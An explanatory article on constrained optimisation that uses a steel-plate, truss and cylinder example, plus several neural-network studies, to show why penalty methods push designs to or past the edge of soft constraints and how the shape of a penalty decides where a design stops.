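# Why optimisers push designs to the edge of soft constraints

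## Objectives, constraints and penalties

Constrained optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that looks for the best design within a set of limits. Engineers use it to find the lightest wing that will carry its load, and machine-learning researchers use it to train accurate models that are small enough for a given device. An optimiser is the procedure, nearly always a computer program, that does the search. Many optimisers can only make one number smaller, so they cannot handle a limit directly. Their users therefore turn the limit into a penalty, an amount added to that number when a design breaks the limit. Designs found this way tend to lie right at the limit or slightly past it.

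### A plate at least 4 mm thick

Suppose a manufacturer needs a steel plate. Its thickness is x millimetres, its cost is 0.5x in some unit of money, and it must be at least 4 mm thick. The cost is the *objective*, the number that the optimiser makes as small as it can. (Some problems call for the largest value instead, as with accuracy, and a minus sign converts one kind into the other.) The requirement on thickness is a *constraint*. Mathematicians usually write a constraint as a function that must not be positive, which for the plate is g(x) = 4 − x. The whole problem is then:

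minimise f(x) = 0.5x subject to g(x) = 4 − x ≤ 0

The numbers come from an example in *Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter on structural design. The chapter does not tie them to a physical object, and it writes the same limit as x − 4 ≥ 0.

A 6 mm plate costs 3 and has g = −2, so it meets the constraint with 2 mm to spare. A 3 mm plate costs 1.5 but has g = 1, so it is 1 mm too thin. Thicknesses of 4 mm and above make up the *feasible region*, and everything thinner is the forbidden region. The *boundary* between them is the point x = 4, where g(x) = 0.

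It is easy to see that the best plate is 4 mm thick and costs 2, but real problems are harder. The same textbook chapter reports a study of a long composite wing in which up to 146 variables controlled the thickness of different parts, subject to limits on stress and displacement. Increasing the number of variables from 13 to 146 reduced the final mass from 887 kg to 513 kg. But no one can write the boundary of such a problem as a simple equation like "x = 4", so the designer has to run a computer model of the structure to learn whether a given wing meets these limits.

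A *hard constraint* is a limit that no cost saving can justify breaking. If a plate thinner than 4 mm would burst and injure someone, the 4 mm minimum is a hard constraint. A *soft constraint* is a limit that can be broken for a finite penalty. For example, an American fuel-economy law of the 1970s set a target average of 27.5 miles per gallon for new cars in 1985 and fined manufacturers that missed it in proportion to the shortfall. A company had a financial reason to pay the fine if the next tenth of a mile per gallon cost more than the fine did.

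An optimisation program can treat a strict real-world limit as a soft constraint. For example, a model built to run on a phone is useless if it does not fit in the phone's memory. Yet Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that developers often handle the memory budget by adding a penalty for size to the training objective and retraining with different penalties until the model fits. Their paper concerns deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, where this practice is common.

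### Gradient descent

Most neural-network training uses some form of *gradient descent*, which amounts to walking downhill in small steps. At the current design the program works out the slope of the objective, meaning how fast the objective rises as x increases. It then moves x a short way in the direction that lowers the objective:

new x = x − η × slope

The number η is the step size. With many variables, each has its own slope, and the list of slopes is the *gradient*. All the variables move at the same time, each according to its own slope.

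The slope of the plate's cost is 0.5 at every thickness, so with η = 0.4 each step removes 0.2 mm. A plate that starts at 5 mm reaches 4 mm after five steps. The sixth step takes it to 3.8 mm, because the cost has the same slope below 4 mm as above it. After twenty-five steps the thickness is zero, and further steps make both the thickness and the cost negative.

Now add a penalty. A common choice is the square of the violation, multiplied by a number ρ called the *penalty weight*:

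F(x) = 0.5x + ρ × max(0, 4 − x)²

The expression max(0, 4 − x) is the amount by which the plate is too thin, or zero if it is thick enough. The weight ρ sets the size of the penalty for a violation, in units of the objective. With ρ = 1, a 3 mm plate has a penalty of 1.

At 4 mm and above, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so the first six steps are exactly as before and the plate again reaches 3.8 mm. Here the descent changes. The cost still contributes a slope of 0.5, but the penalty contributes −0.4, which leaves 0.1. The seventh step removes 0.04 mm instead of 0.2, the eighth removes 0.008 mm, and the steps die away near 3.75 mm, a little inside the forbidden region, for reasons that lie in the penalty's shape. (The step size matters too. With η = 1 the plate would bounce between 4 mm and 3.5 mm for ever.)

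Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current design. It includes no separate test of whether a design is allowed, so the limit affects the outcome only through the slope that the penalty adds.

### Why practitioners use penalties

The program could also impose a limit by moving the design back to the nearest allowed one after each step, which is known as *projection*. For the plate, this takes one line of code: if x is below 4, set it to 4. But for a limit on the stress in a wing, or on how often a language model gives unsafe answers, there is usually no formula for the nearest allowed design, and finding it could be as hard as solving the original problem.

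A penalty avoids this by turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which *Constrained Optimization* singles out as its attraction. Ramirez and colleagues explain the appeal for deep learning more fully. Standard training software can minimise the combined objective as it stands, with no projections or extra variables to track. The objective and the constraint only need to have derivatives. Each training step also takes about as much computation as it did without the penalty, because a single backward pass (the calculation that produces the slopes for all of a network's parameters) covers both terms.

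Engineering has moved further away from penalties than machine learning. According to *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on engineering design, gradient-based optimisers no longer use penalties directly, because penalty methods have trouble converging to the true solution and more effective methods have replaced them. Penalties remain common in gradient-free optimisers, which compare designs without calculating slopes. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of a textbook on numerical optimisation, notes that the main software packages leave out the squared penalty, but that practitioners with only a few constraints often use it, sometimes with one large weight chosen in advance. Penalties are also widespread in computer simulations of mechanical structures. *Finite element methods for elastic contact* (Gustafsson and Stenberg, 2025) studies their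 use for solid bodies that press against each other, where the penalty acts like a layer of springs between the surfaces, and describes the engineering literature as rather vague on how to choose the weight.

### Violation penalties and weighted sums

Many texts use "the penalty method" for two different things. The squared term in the plate example is a *violation penalty*: it is zero while the constraint holds and grows as the violation grows. This is the classical meaning, and the one in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. In deep learning the phrase often refers to a *weighted-sum penalty*, which adds a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity to the objective everywhere, whether or not the design breaks the limit. For the plate, with a weight c, the weighted sum is:

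0.5x + c × (4 − x)

The difference shows up on the feasible side of the boundary. The table sets both weights to 1.

| Thickness (mm) | Cost | Violation penalty | Weighted-sum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Above 4 mm the violation penalty has no effect, and the plate's cost alone determines the next step. The weighted-sum penalty goes negative there, so it becomes an unintended reward for extra thickness. Its slope is −c at every thickness, so the total has slope 0.5 − c. Gradient descent therefore thins the plate without end if c is below 0.5 and thickens it without end if c is above 0.5. If c is exactly 0.5, the total is 2 at every thickness and gives no reason to prefer one plate to another.

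The 4 mm limit also has no effect on the optimiser's steps. It appears only in the constant 4c, which has no slope, so a limit of 7 mm would give the same sequence. The plate is an extreme case because its cost is linear. With a curved cost, a weighted sum can settle at a definite thickness, but that thickness still depends on the weight and not on the stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues make this one of their main objections to weighted sums in deep learning, and they explicitly exempt violation penalties from it. They also accept that a weighted sum may suit a quantity that is a matter of preference and has no clear threshold. For example, the lack of a threshold doesn't matter to someone who wants a smaller network but has no specific memory budget to meet.

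### Where penalty methods came from

The penalty method in optimisation is usually traced to a lecture that the mathematician Richard Courant gave to the American Mathematical Society in May 1941. The printed version, *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations* (Courant, 1943), considers an elastic membrane, like a drumskin, with its rim clamped in place. The clamp is a hard constraint because the rim may not move. Courant replaced it with an extra energy term, a large multiple of the squared movement along the rim, as if stiff springs held the edge. The larger the multiple, the more closely the springs approximate a clamp. Courant remarked that this is true to physics, where a perfectly rigid constraint is only an idealisation of a very strong restoring force. He also noted that a larger multiple makes an accurate answer more laborious to compute, so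 the choice has to be a compromise.

The same lecture describes gradient descent, including the version that proceeds in separate steps, and credits the idea to a 1907 paper by Jacques Hadamard.

In the 1960s Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick built a general theory for problems with inequality limits. Their paper *The Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Technique for Nonlinear Programing, a Primal-Dual Method* took up C. W. Carroll's proposal to replace one constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones, and a book followed in 1968. Much of their work was on the *barrier*, a term that grows without limit as a design nears the boundary from inside the feasible region. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares it to an invisible fence that keeps a dog in a yard by giving it a stronger shock the closer it gets to the edge. In Shanno's account, Ragnar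 Frisch had suggested such a barrier in an unpublished 1955 manuscript, but Fiacco and McCormick were the first to give a complete theory and prove that the sequence of answers converges to the right one. Their computer program was less successful because the computing tools of the time were much less advanced than the theory.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that the plate's cost is exactly what the manufacturer wants to minimise. More often, the program optimises a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what people want. The price of the steel is easy to calculate, but the manufacturer probably wants the lowest total expense over the plate's working life, including repairs and replacements, which is much harder to put into a formula. The constraint can be a stand-in too, since "at least 4 mm" is presumably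 someone's estimate of what "strong enough" requires.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. Steel price and lifetime expense may rise and fall together across the plates that manufacturers usually make, but this relationship may fail for the thinnest plate an optimiser can find.

Optimisation moves the plate towards that thin extreme, and often only a penalty in the program opposes this. Why does the process so often end at the boundary or slightly beyond it, and what determines how far beyond?

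## Why the cheapest allowed design usually lies on the boundary

The plate must be at least 4 mm thick, so a 6 mm plate is allowed, but a 5.9 mm plate is also allowed and costs less. Any plate thicker than 4 mm can likewise be made slightly thinner and cheaper without breaking the limit, so the cheapest allowed plate is exactly 4 mm thick.

Much the same argument applies to larger problems. A constraint is *active* at a design that only just meets it, so the 4 mm limit is active at 4 mm and inactive at 6 mm. Suppose that no constraint is active at the best allowed design.

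1. Every constraint has some room to spare, so a small enough change to the design, in any direction, stays inside the feasible region. (This assumes that the constraint functions have no sudden jumps.)
2. None of these small changes lowers the cost. If one did, it would give a better allowed design.
3. The design therefore lies at the bottom of a valley in the objective itself, and it would still lie there if someone deleted all the constraints.

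So if removing the constraints would let a small change improve the design, at least one of them must be active. *Constrained Optimization* opens with a version of this argument and adds that the minimum lies on the boundary in most practical problems.

The argument covers only small changes. Suppose the plate must be at least 4 mm thick, and the best allowed plate is 6 mm thick, but the cost is lowest at 2 mm. Deleting the limit would then make the 2 mm plate the best, even though the 6 mm plate was not at the limit. This cannot happen if the objective is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a distant design costs less under a convex objective, the first small step towards it already lowers the cost, which step 2 rules out.

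### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The plate has only one boundary point. With many variables, a design can lie on a boundary without being the best, because a cheaper design may lie further along the same boundary. The standard test for a best design is a set of four conditions named after William Karush, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951. It later emerged that Karush had already stated them in an unpublished master's thesis of 1939 (Farina, 2025, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*).

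For constraints g₁ to gₘ, the conditions at a design x are:

∇f(x) + λ₁∇g₁(x) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x) = 0

gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint

λⱼ ≥ 0 for every constraint

λⱼ × gⱼ(x) = 0 for every constraint

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes. Each constraint has a *Lagrange multiplier* λⱼ, which gives the rate at which the minimum cost changes as that constraint is tightened or loosened.

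The first condition requires the effects of any small change on the objective and on the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, to sum to zero. A change that lowers the cost has a negative effect on the objective, so it must have a positive effect on at least one constraint with a positive multiplier. That constraint is already at its limit, so the change breaks it. Williams and Cagan (1994), in *Activity Analysis*, describe this as the constraints blocking every downhill direction.

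The second condition only requires the design to be allowed. The third rules out negative multipliers, because a negative multiplier means the cost would fall if the design moved off that boundary into the feasible region.

The fourth condition, *complementary slackness*, requires the product of a constraint's slack and its multiplier to be zero, so either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. Farina tells students that this is just another way to write that inactive constraints have zero multipliers.

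For the plate, the cost has slope 0.5 and g(x) = 4 − x has slope −1. The first condition becomes 0.5 − λ = 0, so λ = 0.5. Because λ is not zero, complementary slackness requires g(x) = 0, so the limit is active and x = 4.

The conditions are generally necessary but not sufficient, and one worked example in *Constrained Optimization* contains several points that satisfy them without being minima. They are sufficient if the objective and the constraints are all convex and at least one design satisfies every constraint with room to spare. They can also fail at the best design. Farina gives an example in which the feasible region narrows to a sharp tip and the best design is at the tip, where no set of multipliers balances the slopes. The three-step argument above still applies there because it does not use multipliers, so the best design is still on the boundary.

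### A truss with one active limit

*Constrained Optimization* applies the conditions to a truss, a frame of straight bars, with four bars. Three of the bars share one cross-sectional area, x₁, and the fourth has its own, x₂. (The chapter scales both areas by the load and the stiffness of the material, so they have no units.) The task is to find the lightest truss that is strong enough and does not sag too far at its free end:

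minimise 3x₁ + √3 x₂

subject to 18/x₁ + 6√3/x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ ≥ 5.73 and x₂ ≥ 7.17

The first constraint limits the sag, and the other two limit the stress in the bars. In this truss the load alone determines the force in each bar, so a limit on a bar's stress sets a minimum area for that bar.

The sag limit must be active. If it were inactive, its multiplier would be zero, and the first condition would then require positive multipliers for both stress limits. Both stress limits would therefore be active, which would fix the areas at 5.73 and 7.17. That truss would weigh only 29.6, but its sag would be 4.59, which exceeds the limit of 3.

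Now suppose that it is the only active limit. The first condition gives one equation for each area:

3 = 18λ/x₁² and √3 = 6√3 λ/x₂²

These simplify to λ = x₁²/6 and λ = x₂²/6, so the two areas are equal. Putting equal areas into the sag limit gives x₁ = x₂ = 9.464, a weight of 44.78 and a multiplier λ of 14.93. The problem is convex, so this is the lightest allowed truss.

| Quantity | Value at the best design | Limit | Multiplier |
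|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 3 | at most 3 | 14.93 |
| Area of the first three bars | 9.464 | at least 5.73 | 0 |
| Area of the fourth bar | 9.464 | at least 7.17 | 0 |

An engineer could delete both stress limits and get the same truss. Deleting the sag limit instead would cut the weight by about a third and move the design to the point where the two stress limits meet. Without any of the three limits, the lightest truss would contain no material.

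The chapter also solves the truss with a *method of feasible directions*, which steers each step away from the boundary. The search starts from areas of 11.61 and 7.17, where the sag limit and one stress limit are both active and the weight is 47.25. The first step heads into the feasible region, but the weight keeps falling in that direction, so the step ends only when it reaches a constraint, which is again the sag limit. The second step ends at the same limit, with the weight down to 46.22. The search keeps returning to the boundary because the lighter designs are there.

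### How many limits are active

The plate has one design variable and the truss has two, and each has one active constraint. *Constrained Optimization* says that most optimisation problems have about as many active constraints as design variables, or slightly fewer. The chapter uses this as a rule of thumb for choosing a first penalty weight and gives no survey to support it. If the rule holds, the best design of a wing with 146 variables would typically lie on a hundred or more boundaries at once.

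When a design sits on as many limits as it has variables, those limits alone usually fix the design, just as two lines on a map fix the point where they cross. Linear programming, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, is the extreme case. If such a problem has a best design and its feasible region has corners, at least one corner is a best design.

In *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, Papalambros (1993) observes that early models of a design problem often have solutions of this kind, and recommends finding them early, while there is still time to revise the model, because they usually reveal little about trade-offs. For example, the plate's best thickness is still 4 mm if the price of steel rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per millimetre.

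### Monotonicity analysis

Engineering objectives are often *monotonic*, meaning they only rise, or only fall, as a variable increases. For example, a thicker bar always weighs more. *Design Optimized*, the website for Panos Papalambros and Douglass Wilde's textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, gives this as the reason design models so often have their optima on a boundary.

The same two engineers turned the observation into a method in *Global Non-Iterative Design Optimization Using Monotonicity Analysis* (Papalambros and Wilde, 1979). If the cost rises with a variable, some active constraint must prevent that variable from getting smaller at the best design. An engineer can often identify this constraint from the directions of the slopes, before any numerical search.

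Wilde's own example was a hydraulic cylinder, and Williams and Cagan use it to test a program that automates this kind of reasoning. The cylinder's weight is approximated by its inside diameter plus twice its wall thickness. The cylinder must deliver a minimum force and have a minimum wall thickness, and the pressure and the stress in the wall must not exceed set limits.

A smaller diameter saves weight but reduces the force, so the force requirement must be active. A thinner wall also saves weight, so either the minimum thickness or the stress limit must be active. If the stress limit is inactive, the wall is at its minimum thickness. The pressure must then be at its maximum too, because otherwise raising it would deliver the same force from a narrower, lighter cylinder.

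So either the force and stress limits are both active, or the force, thickness and pressure limits are all active. The program reaches the same two cases and discards the interior of the feasible region. With the numbers that Williams and Cagan chose, no allowed design fits the first case, so the second must hold. The force and stress formulas leave three of the cylinder's five variables free, and the three active limits fix those three.

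Monotonicity analysis also helps check a model for missing constraints. If the cost rises with a variable and no constraint stops that variable from shrinking, the model has no sensible answer. The plate, for example, reached a negative thickness when its thickness had no lower limit. Principles of Optimal Design calls leaving something out the easiest and most common modelling mistake.

### What gradient descent does near the limit

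The boundary argument concerns where the best design is. Gradient descent with a violation penalty gets close to that design for a simpler reason. As the plate's descent from 5 mm showed, the penalty has no slope until the plate is too thin, so the penalty weight ρ has no effect before then. Up to that point, the steps are exactly the same for ρ = 1 and ρ = 1,000.

Even the step that crosses the limit is the same for every weight. Smaller steps make the first violation smaller but do not prevent it.

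A search that penalises violations therefore spends much of its time among designs that break the limits. *Constrained Optimization* warns that if the user has to stop the search early, for example because computer time runs out, the resulting design may be useless.

### When the best design is inside the region

Not every objective keeps falling until it reaches a limit. Suppose the manufacturer also counts repairs, and that thin plates need more of them, so that the expected cost of repairs is 18/x. The total cost is then:

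f(x) = 0.5x + 18/x

Its slope is 0.5 − 18/x², which is zero at 6 mm. The total cost there is 6, compared with 6.5 at 4 mm. The best plate is now inside the feasible region, so the 4 mm limit is inactive and its multiplier is zero. If gradient descent starts from a thicker plate and takes reasonably small steps, it slows down as it nears 6 mm and never reaches the limit, so the penalty never applies.

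Adding a repair cost does not always move the best design off the boundary. If repairs cost only 2/x, the total cost is lowest at 2 mm, which is too thin, so the best allowed plate is again 4 mm thick. The result depends on whether the objective's own minimum falls inside the feasible region.

Some engineers expect the best design to usually lie away from the boundary. The eighth law in *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, a list of maxims on a University of Maryland website, is that the optimum in nature is nearly always somewhere in the middle, and that engineers should "distrust assertions that the optimum is at an extreme point".

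Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, notes that linear programming instead puts optima at the extremes, and offers two ways to reconcile these views. Nature may be close to linear over a useful range but curve enough near the extremes to move the optimum away from them. Or, when a model puts the optimum at an extreme, something unrealistic in the model may have put it there. The plate fits the second explanation if its cost formula leaves out repairs that cost 18/x. The 4 mm answer then results from that omission, and adding the repair cost moves the optimum to 6 mm.

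One reader of Cook's post objected that Akin's eighth law might reflect selection bias, because people tend not to think of a problem as an optimisation problem when the answer is obviously at an extreme. Another noted that the eighth law seems to contradict the thirteenth, which holds that nothing justifies making a design better than its requirements. An engineer who follows the thirteenth law will aim for the boundary on purpose.

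Both laws can be good advice, depending on where the limit comes from. If a customer has specified a plate of at least 4 mm and will pay nothing for extra thickness, a 4 mm plate is the right answer, provided the manufacturer can measure and produce that thickness accurately. But an optimum at exactly 4 mm is a reason to add failures to the cost formula if the limit was only a rough guard against failures that the formula omits.

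## How the shape of a penalty decides where the design stops

With a penalty weight of 1, gradient descent left the plate about 3.75 mm thick, a quarter of a millimetre below the 4 mm minimum. This shortfall comes from the penalty's shape. Other shapes would have stopped the thinning at exactly 4 mm or slightly above it.

### Quadratic penalties

The plate's penalised cost was:

F(x) = 0.5x + ρ × max(0, 4 − x)²

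Below 4 mm, its slope is 0.5 − 2ρ(4 − x). Descent settles where the slope is zero, which is at:

x = 4 − 0.25/ρ

A weight of 10 gives 3.975 mm and a weight of 100 gives 3.9975 mm, but no finite weight gives 4 mm, because the square of a small violation is much smaller than the violation. With ρ = 1, making the plate 0.01 mm too thin saves 0.005 in steel and adds a penalty of only 0.0001. Raising ρ to 100 increases that penalty to 0.01, which is more than the saving, but a violation of 0.001 mm still saves 0.0005 and adds a penalty of only 0.0001.

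The same calculation works for any smooth problem with one active limit. At the stopping point of a quadratic penalty, the slopes satisfy:

∇f(x) + 2ρg(x)∇g(x) = 0

The first Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition is the same equation with the multiplier λ in place of 2ρg(x). As the weight grows, the stopping point approaches the best allowed design and 2ρg(x) approaches λ. The violation is therefore roughly:

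g(x) ≈ λ/(2ρ)

The plate's multiplier is 0.5, which gives 0.25/ρ again. The four-bar truss had a multiplier of 14.93 on its sag limit, so a penalty weight of 100 would let it sag about 0.07 beyond the limit of 3. Textbooks differ on the constant, and *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* multiplies the squared violation by half the weight, which gives λ/ρ.

*Exterior Penalty*, a documentation page for the engineering optimisation library GEMSEO, says that the solution "will always violate the constraints". This is true only if the limit has a positive multiplier, so it does not apply to the plate whose repairs cost 18/x.

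If the multiplier is small, a modest penalty weight is enough. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) uses this to explain why penalties often work well in statistics. Under the paper's conditions, the multipliers in maximum-likelihood and least-squares fitting tend towards zero as the sample grows. The argument may fail in deep learning, where a network can have far more parameters than there are observations.

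*Constrained Optimization* works through a two-variable example, minimising x₁² + 10x₂² subject to x₁ + x₂ = 4. The best allowed design has an objective value of about 14.5, and the multiplier is 7.27. The table shows where the search stops with the penalty ρ(4 − x₁ − x₂)².

| Weight ρ | x₁ + x₂ | Shortfall from 4 | λ/(2ρ) | Cost | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.905 | 3.636 | 3.99 | 7.62 |
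| 10 | 3.67 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 12.22 | 13.33 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 14.28 | 14.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 14.52 | 14.53 |

(The chapter prints 14.144 for the cost plus penalty at weight 100. This must be a misprint for 14.414, because the cost alone is already higher than 14.144.)

The violation formula gives nearly double the actual violation at weight 1, where the search stops far from the best allowed design, but it is accurate from weight 100 upwards. Fiacco and McCormick showed that the stopping point is approximately a + b/ρ when the weight ρ is large, so two runs are enough to estimate a, the answer for an infinite weight. The runs at weights 10 and 100 give an estimate of 3.997 for the sum, which is slightly closer to 4 than the result of the run at weight 1,000.

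A weight that is too low can leave the problem with no solution. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the example of minimising −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1. The best allowed design is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. But the objective falls faster and faster as x₁ moves away from zero, and with any weight below 10 (in the chapter's convention) it falls faster than the penalty rises. The penalised problem then has no minimum, and the search usually diverges. Weights just above 10 give a minimum in the wrong place. A weight of 11 puts it at x₁ = 11, and a weight of 20 puts it at x₁ = 2.

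### Linear penalties

A linear penalty charges for the violation itself instead of its square:

0.5x + ρ × max(0, 4 − x)

Below 4 mm the slope is 0.5 − ρ. If ρ is more than 0.5, this slope is negative, so descent thickens any plate thinner than 4 mm. Above 4 mm the slope is 0.5, so descent thins the plate. The minimum is therefore at exactly 4 mm, whether ρ is 0.6 or 600. If ρ is less than 0.5, descent thins the plate without end, as it does under a weighted-sum penalty with the same weight.

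Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if some finite weight gives the true constrained optimum. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, the linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the largest multiplier. The chapter compares quadratic and linear penalties on the problem of minimising x₁ + x₂ on a circle, where the best point is (−1, −1) and the multiplier has size 0.5. A quadratic penalty with weight 1 stops near (−1.1, −1.1), while a linear penalty with any weight above 0.5 has its minimum at exactly (−1, −1).

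The chapter's theorem is local, meaning it compares the best design only with its neighbours. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning trained models, proves a global version in which each constraint has its own weight, which only has to exceed that constraint's multiplier, λ. The proof assumes that no violation, however large, saves more than λ per unit, so a penalty of more than λ per unit always outweighs the saving. The plate meets this assumption because each millimetre below 4 mm saves exactly 0.5.

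The objective −5x₁² + x₂² does not meet this condition. A linear penalty with a weight of 20 creates a local minimum at x₁ = 1, but a search that starts beyond x₁ = 2 still increases x₁ without limit. No weight prevents this, because the squared term in x₁ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of the distance past the constraint.

#### Why an exact penalty needs a kink

The linear penalty's slope jumps from −ρ to zero at the limit, which gives its graph a corner. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves that penalties of this general kind cannot be exact without such a corner. A violation penalty is zero at the limit and never negative, so the limit is one of its lowest points, and a smooth penalty must have zero slope there. The total then has the same slope at the limit as the objective alone, which for the plate is 0.5 whatever the weight, so the first small step into the forbidden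 region always lowers the total. *Penalty and Barrier Methods* (O'Leary, 2008) makes the same point, describing the quadratic penalty as too flat at the constraint.

The kink makes the search harder. Suppose the plate starts at 5 mm with ρ = 1 and a step size of 0.4. It reaches 4 mm, goes on to 3.8 mm, and then alternates between the two, because the slope does not shrink as the plate nears the limit. With ρ = 10, the step back from 3.8 mm takes it to 7.6 mm. The minimum is still at 4 mm, but the program must keep shortening its steps to settle there.

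Some control engineers combine the two shapes. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly plans a machine's next moves by solving an optimisation problem, and a disturbance can make it impossible to meet every limit. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* explains that designers typically add a linear term to the penalty so that the controller meets every limit whenever it can. If the term is too small, the controller may break limits it could have met, and the paper shows by example that a large term can also do harm.

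#### Linear penalties in neural networks

Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, 2026) compared the two penalty shapes on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They also required the network to reconstruct each image from a short internal code with a mean squared error of at most 0.01, so every training image had its own constraint. They trained for 250 passes through the data and raised the penalty weight by 1% after each pass.

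With a starting weight of 100, the linear penalty satisfied 77.7% of the training constraints and the quadratic penalty satisfied 11.5%. But the quadratic penalty is weaker at the same weight, because squaring such small errors makes them far smaller. A linear penalty that starts at 50 and a quadratic one that starts at 10,000 make a fairer comparison, because they gave almost the same average violation (0.000083 and 0.000085) and similar classification accuracy (97.5% and 97.2%). The linear penalty still satisfied more of the constraints, 72.7% against 64.6%. The quadratic penalty left many images just over the limit, where its slope is almost zero.

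An exact penalty puts the minimum at a point that satisfies the constraint, but training may not stay there. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained small networks to fit noisy data with a curve that must never slope downwards. Without a penalty, the curve sloped downwards at about 24% of the points they checked. A linear penalty reduced this to 0.6%, but only 2 of 100 runs ended with no violations.

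They attribute the failures mainly to drift. Once the curve satisfies the constraint, the penalty has no slope, so further training on the data can push the curve back over the limit before the penalty acts again. They applied the penalty at 200 points but checked 10,000, so some violations may also have fallen between the penalised points. Their method keeps a corrective slope on the allowed side as well. It had no violations in the 100 runs, but its average error on the data was slightly higher.

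### Barriers

A barrier also acts on the allowed side. The most common kind uses a logarithm, with a strength τ:

0.5x − τ log(x − 4)

The slope is 0.5 − τ/(x − 4), which is zero at:

x = 4 + 2τ

The plate stops at 4.2 mm when the strength τ is 0.1 and at 4.02 mm when τ is 0.01. It always stops inside the feasible region, but closer to the edge as τ shrinks. The plate meets the limit but costs more than it has to. At τ = 0.1, it costs 2.1 instead of 2.

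O'Leary derives the general rule that the multiplier λ times the unused room equals τ, so the unused room is τ/λ. A larger multiplier brings the design closer to the limit under a barrier but pushes it further past the limit under a quadratic penalty.

The barrier is undefined at or beyond the limit, so the search must start strictly inside the limit and stay there. Suppose the plate starts at 5 mm with τ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.4. The fifth step takes it to 4.04 mm and the sixth to 3.94 mm, where the logarithm is undefined. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization* advises checking the constraints at every step and shortening any step that crosses a limit.

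For a neural network, even finding an allowed starting point can be hard. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, avoided this problem with a penalty that follows the logarithm until just before the limit and then continues as a straight line, so it also works in the forbidden region. *Constrained Optimization* describes an older version by Haftka and Starnes, who joined an inverse barrier, 1/g, to a quadratic curve.

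Kervadec and colleagues tested their extended barrier on finding the prostate in medical scans, using only a box drawn around the organ. One constraint required the marked region to stretch across the box, and another forbade any marking outside it. The network could satisfy the first by marking the whole image and the second by marking nothing. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true outline, the extended barrier scored 0.81 and a quadratic penalty scored 0. They argue that a penalty stops acting on each constraint once the network satisfies it, so fixing one constraint can break another. They also blame the penalty's very steep slopes at large violations, so the result does not isolate the effect of acting before a constraint is violated.

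### Penalties that start early

A designer can also keep the quadratic penalty and start it at a distance m before the limit:

0.5x + ρ × max(0, 4 + m − x)²

This is the ordinary quadratic penalty for a limit of 4 + m, so the plate stops at:

x = 4 + m − 0.25/ρ

With ρ = 1, setting m = 0.25 stops the plate at exactly 4 mm. But this value of m is λ/(2ρ), and designers rarely know the multiplier λ before they solve the problem. If the price of steel rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per millimetre, λ rises too, and the same penalty stops the plate at 3.85 mm. A larger m gives more protection but may waste material. With m = 1 and the original price, the plate stops at 4.75 mm.

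Starting a linear penalty early gives a more predictable result, because the minimum is at exactly 4 + m for any steel price below ρ. According to Wiedemann and colleagues, a linear penalty with a small margin is typical in deep learning. In their experiment with the rising curve, the margin of 0.000001 was too small to absorb the drift, since the worst violation in a run averaged about 0.0003.

The table shows the four shapes at two steel prices. The weight ρ is 1 throughout, the barrier strength τ is 0.1, and the early penalty starts 0.5 mm before the limit.

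| Penalty | Added to the cost | Stopping point (mm), steel at 0.5 | With these settings | Same settings, steel at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | ρ × max(0, 4 − x)² | 4 − 0.25/ρ | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Linear | ρ × max(0, 4 − x) | 4, if ρ > 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −τ log(x − 4) | 4 + 2τ | 4.20 | 4.125 |
| Early quadratic | ρ × max(0, 4 + m − x)² | 4 + m − 0.25/ρ | 4.25 | 4.10 |

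Only the linear penalty gives the same thickness at both prices, and it would no longer keep the plate at that thickness if steel cost more than 1 per millimetre.

### Why very large weights slow the search

A very large weight ρ makes the quadratic penalty's violation negligible but the minimum hard to reach. On the forbidden side, each step of gradient descent multiplies the plate's distance from the stopping point by 1 − 2ρη, where η is the step size. The distance shrinks only if η is smaller than 1/ρ.

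With ρ = 100, the step size must be below 0.01. The slope above 4 mm is still 0.5, so each step removes less than 0.005 mm. A plate that starts at 10 mm then needs about 1,200 steps to reach 4 mm, compared with about 12 when ρ = 1. Reducing the violation by a factor of 100 therefore makes the search about 100 times longer.

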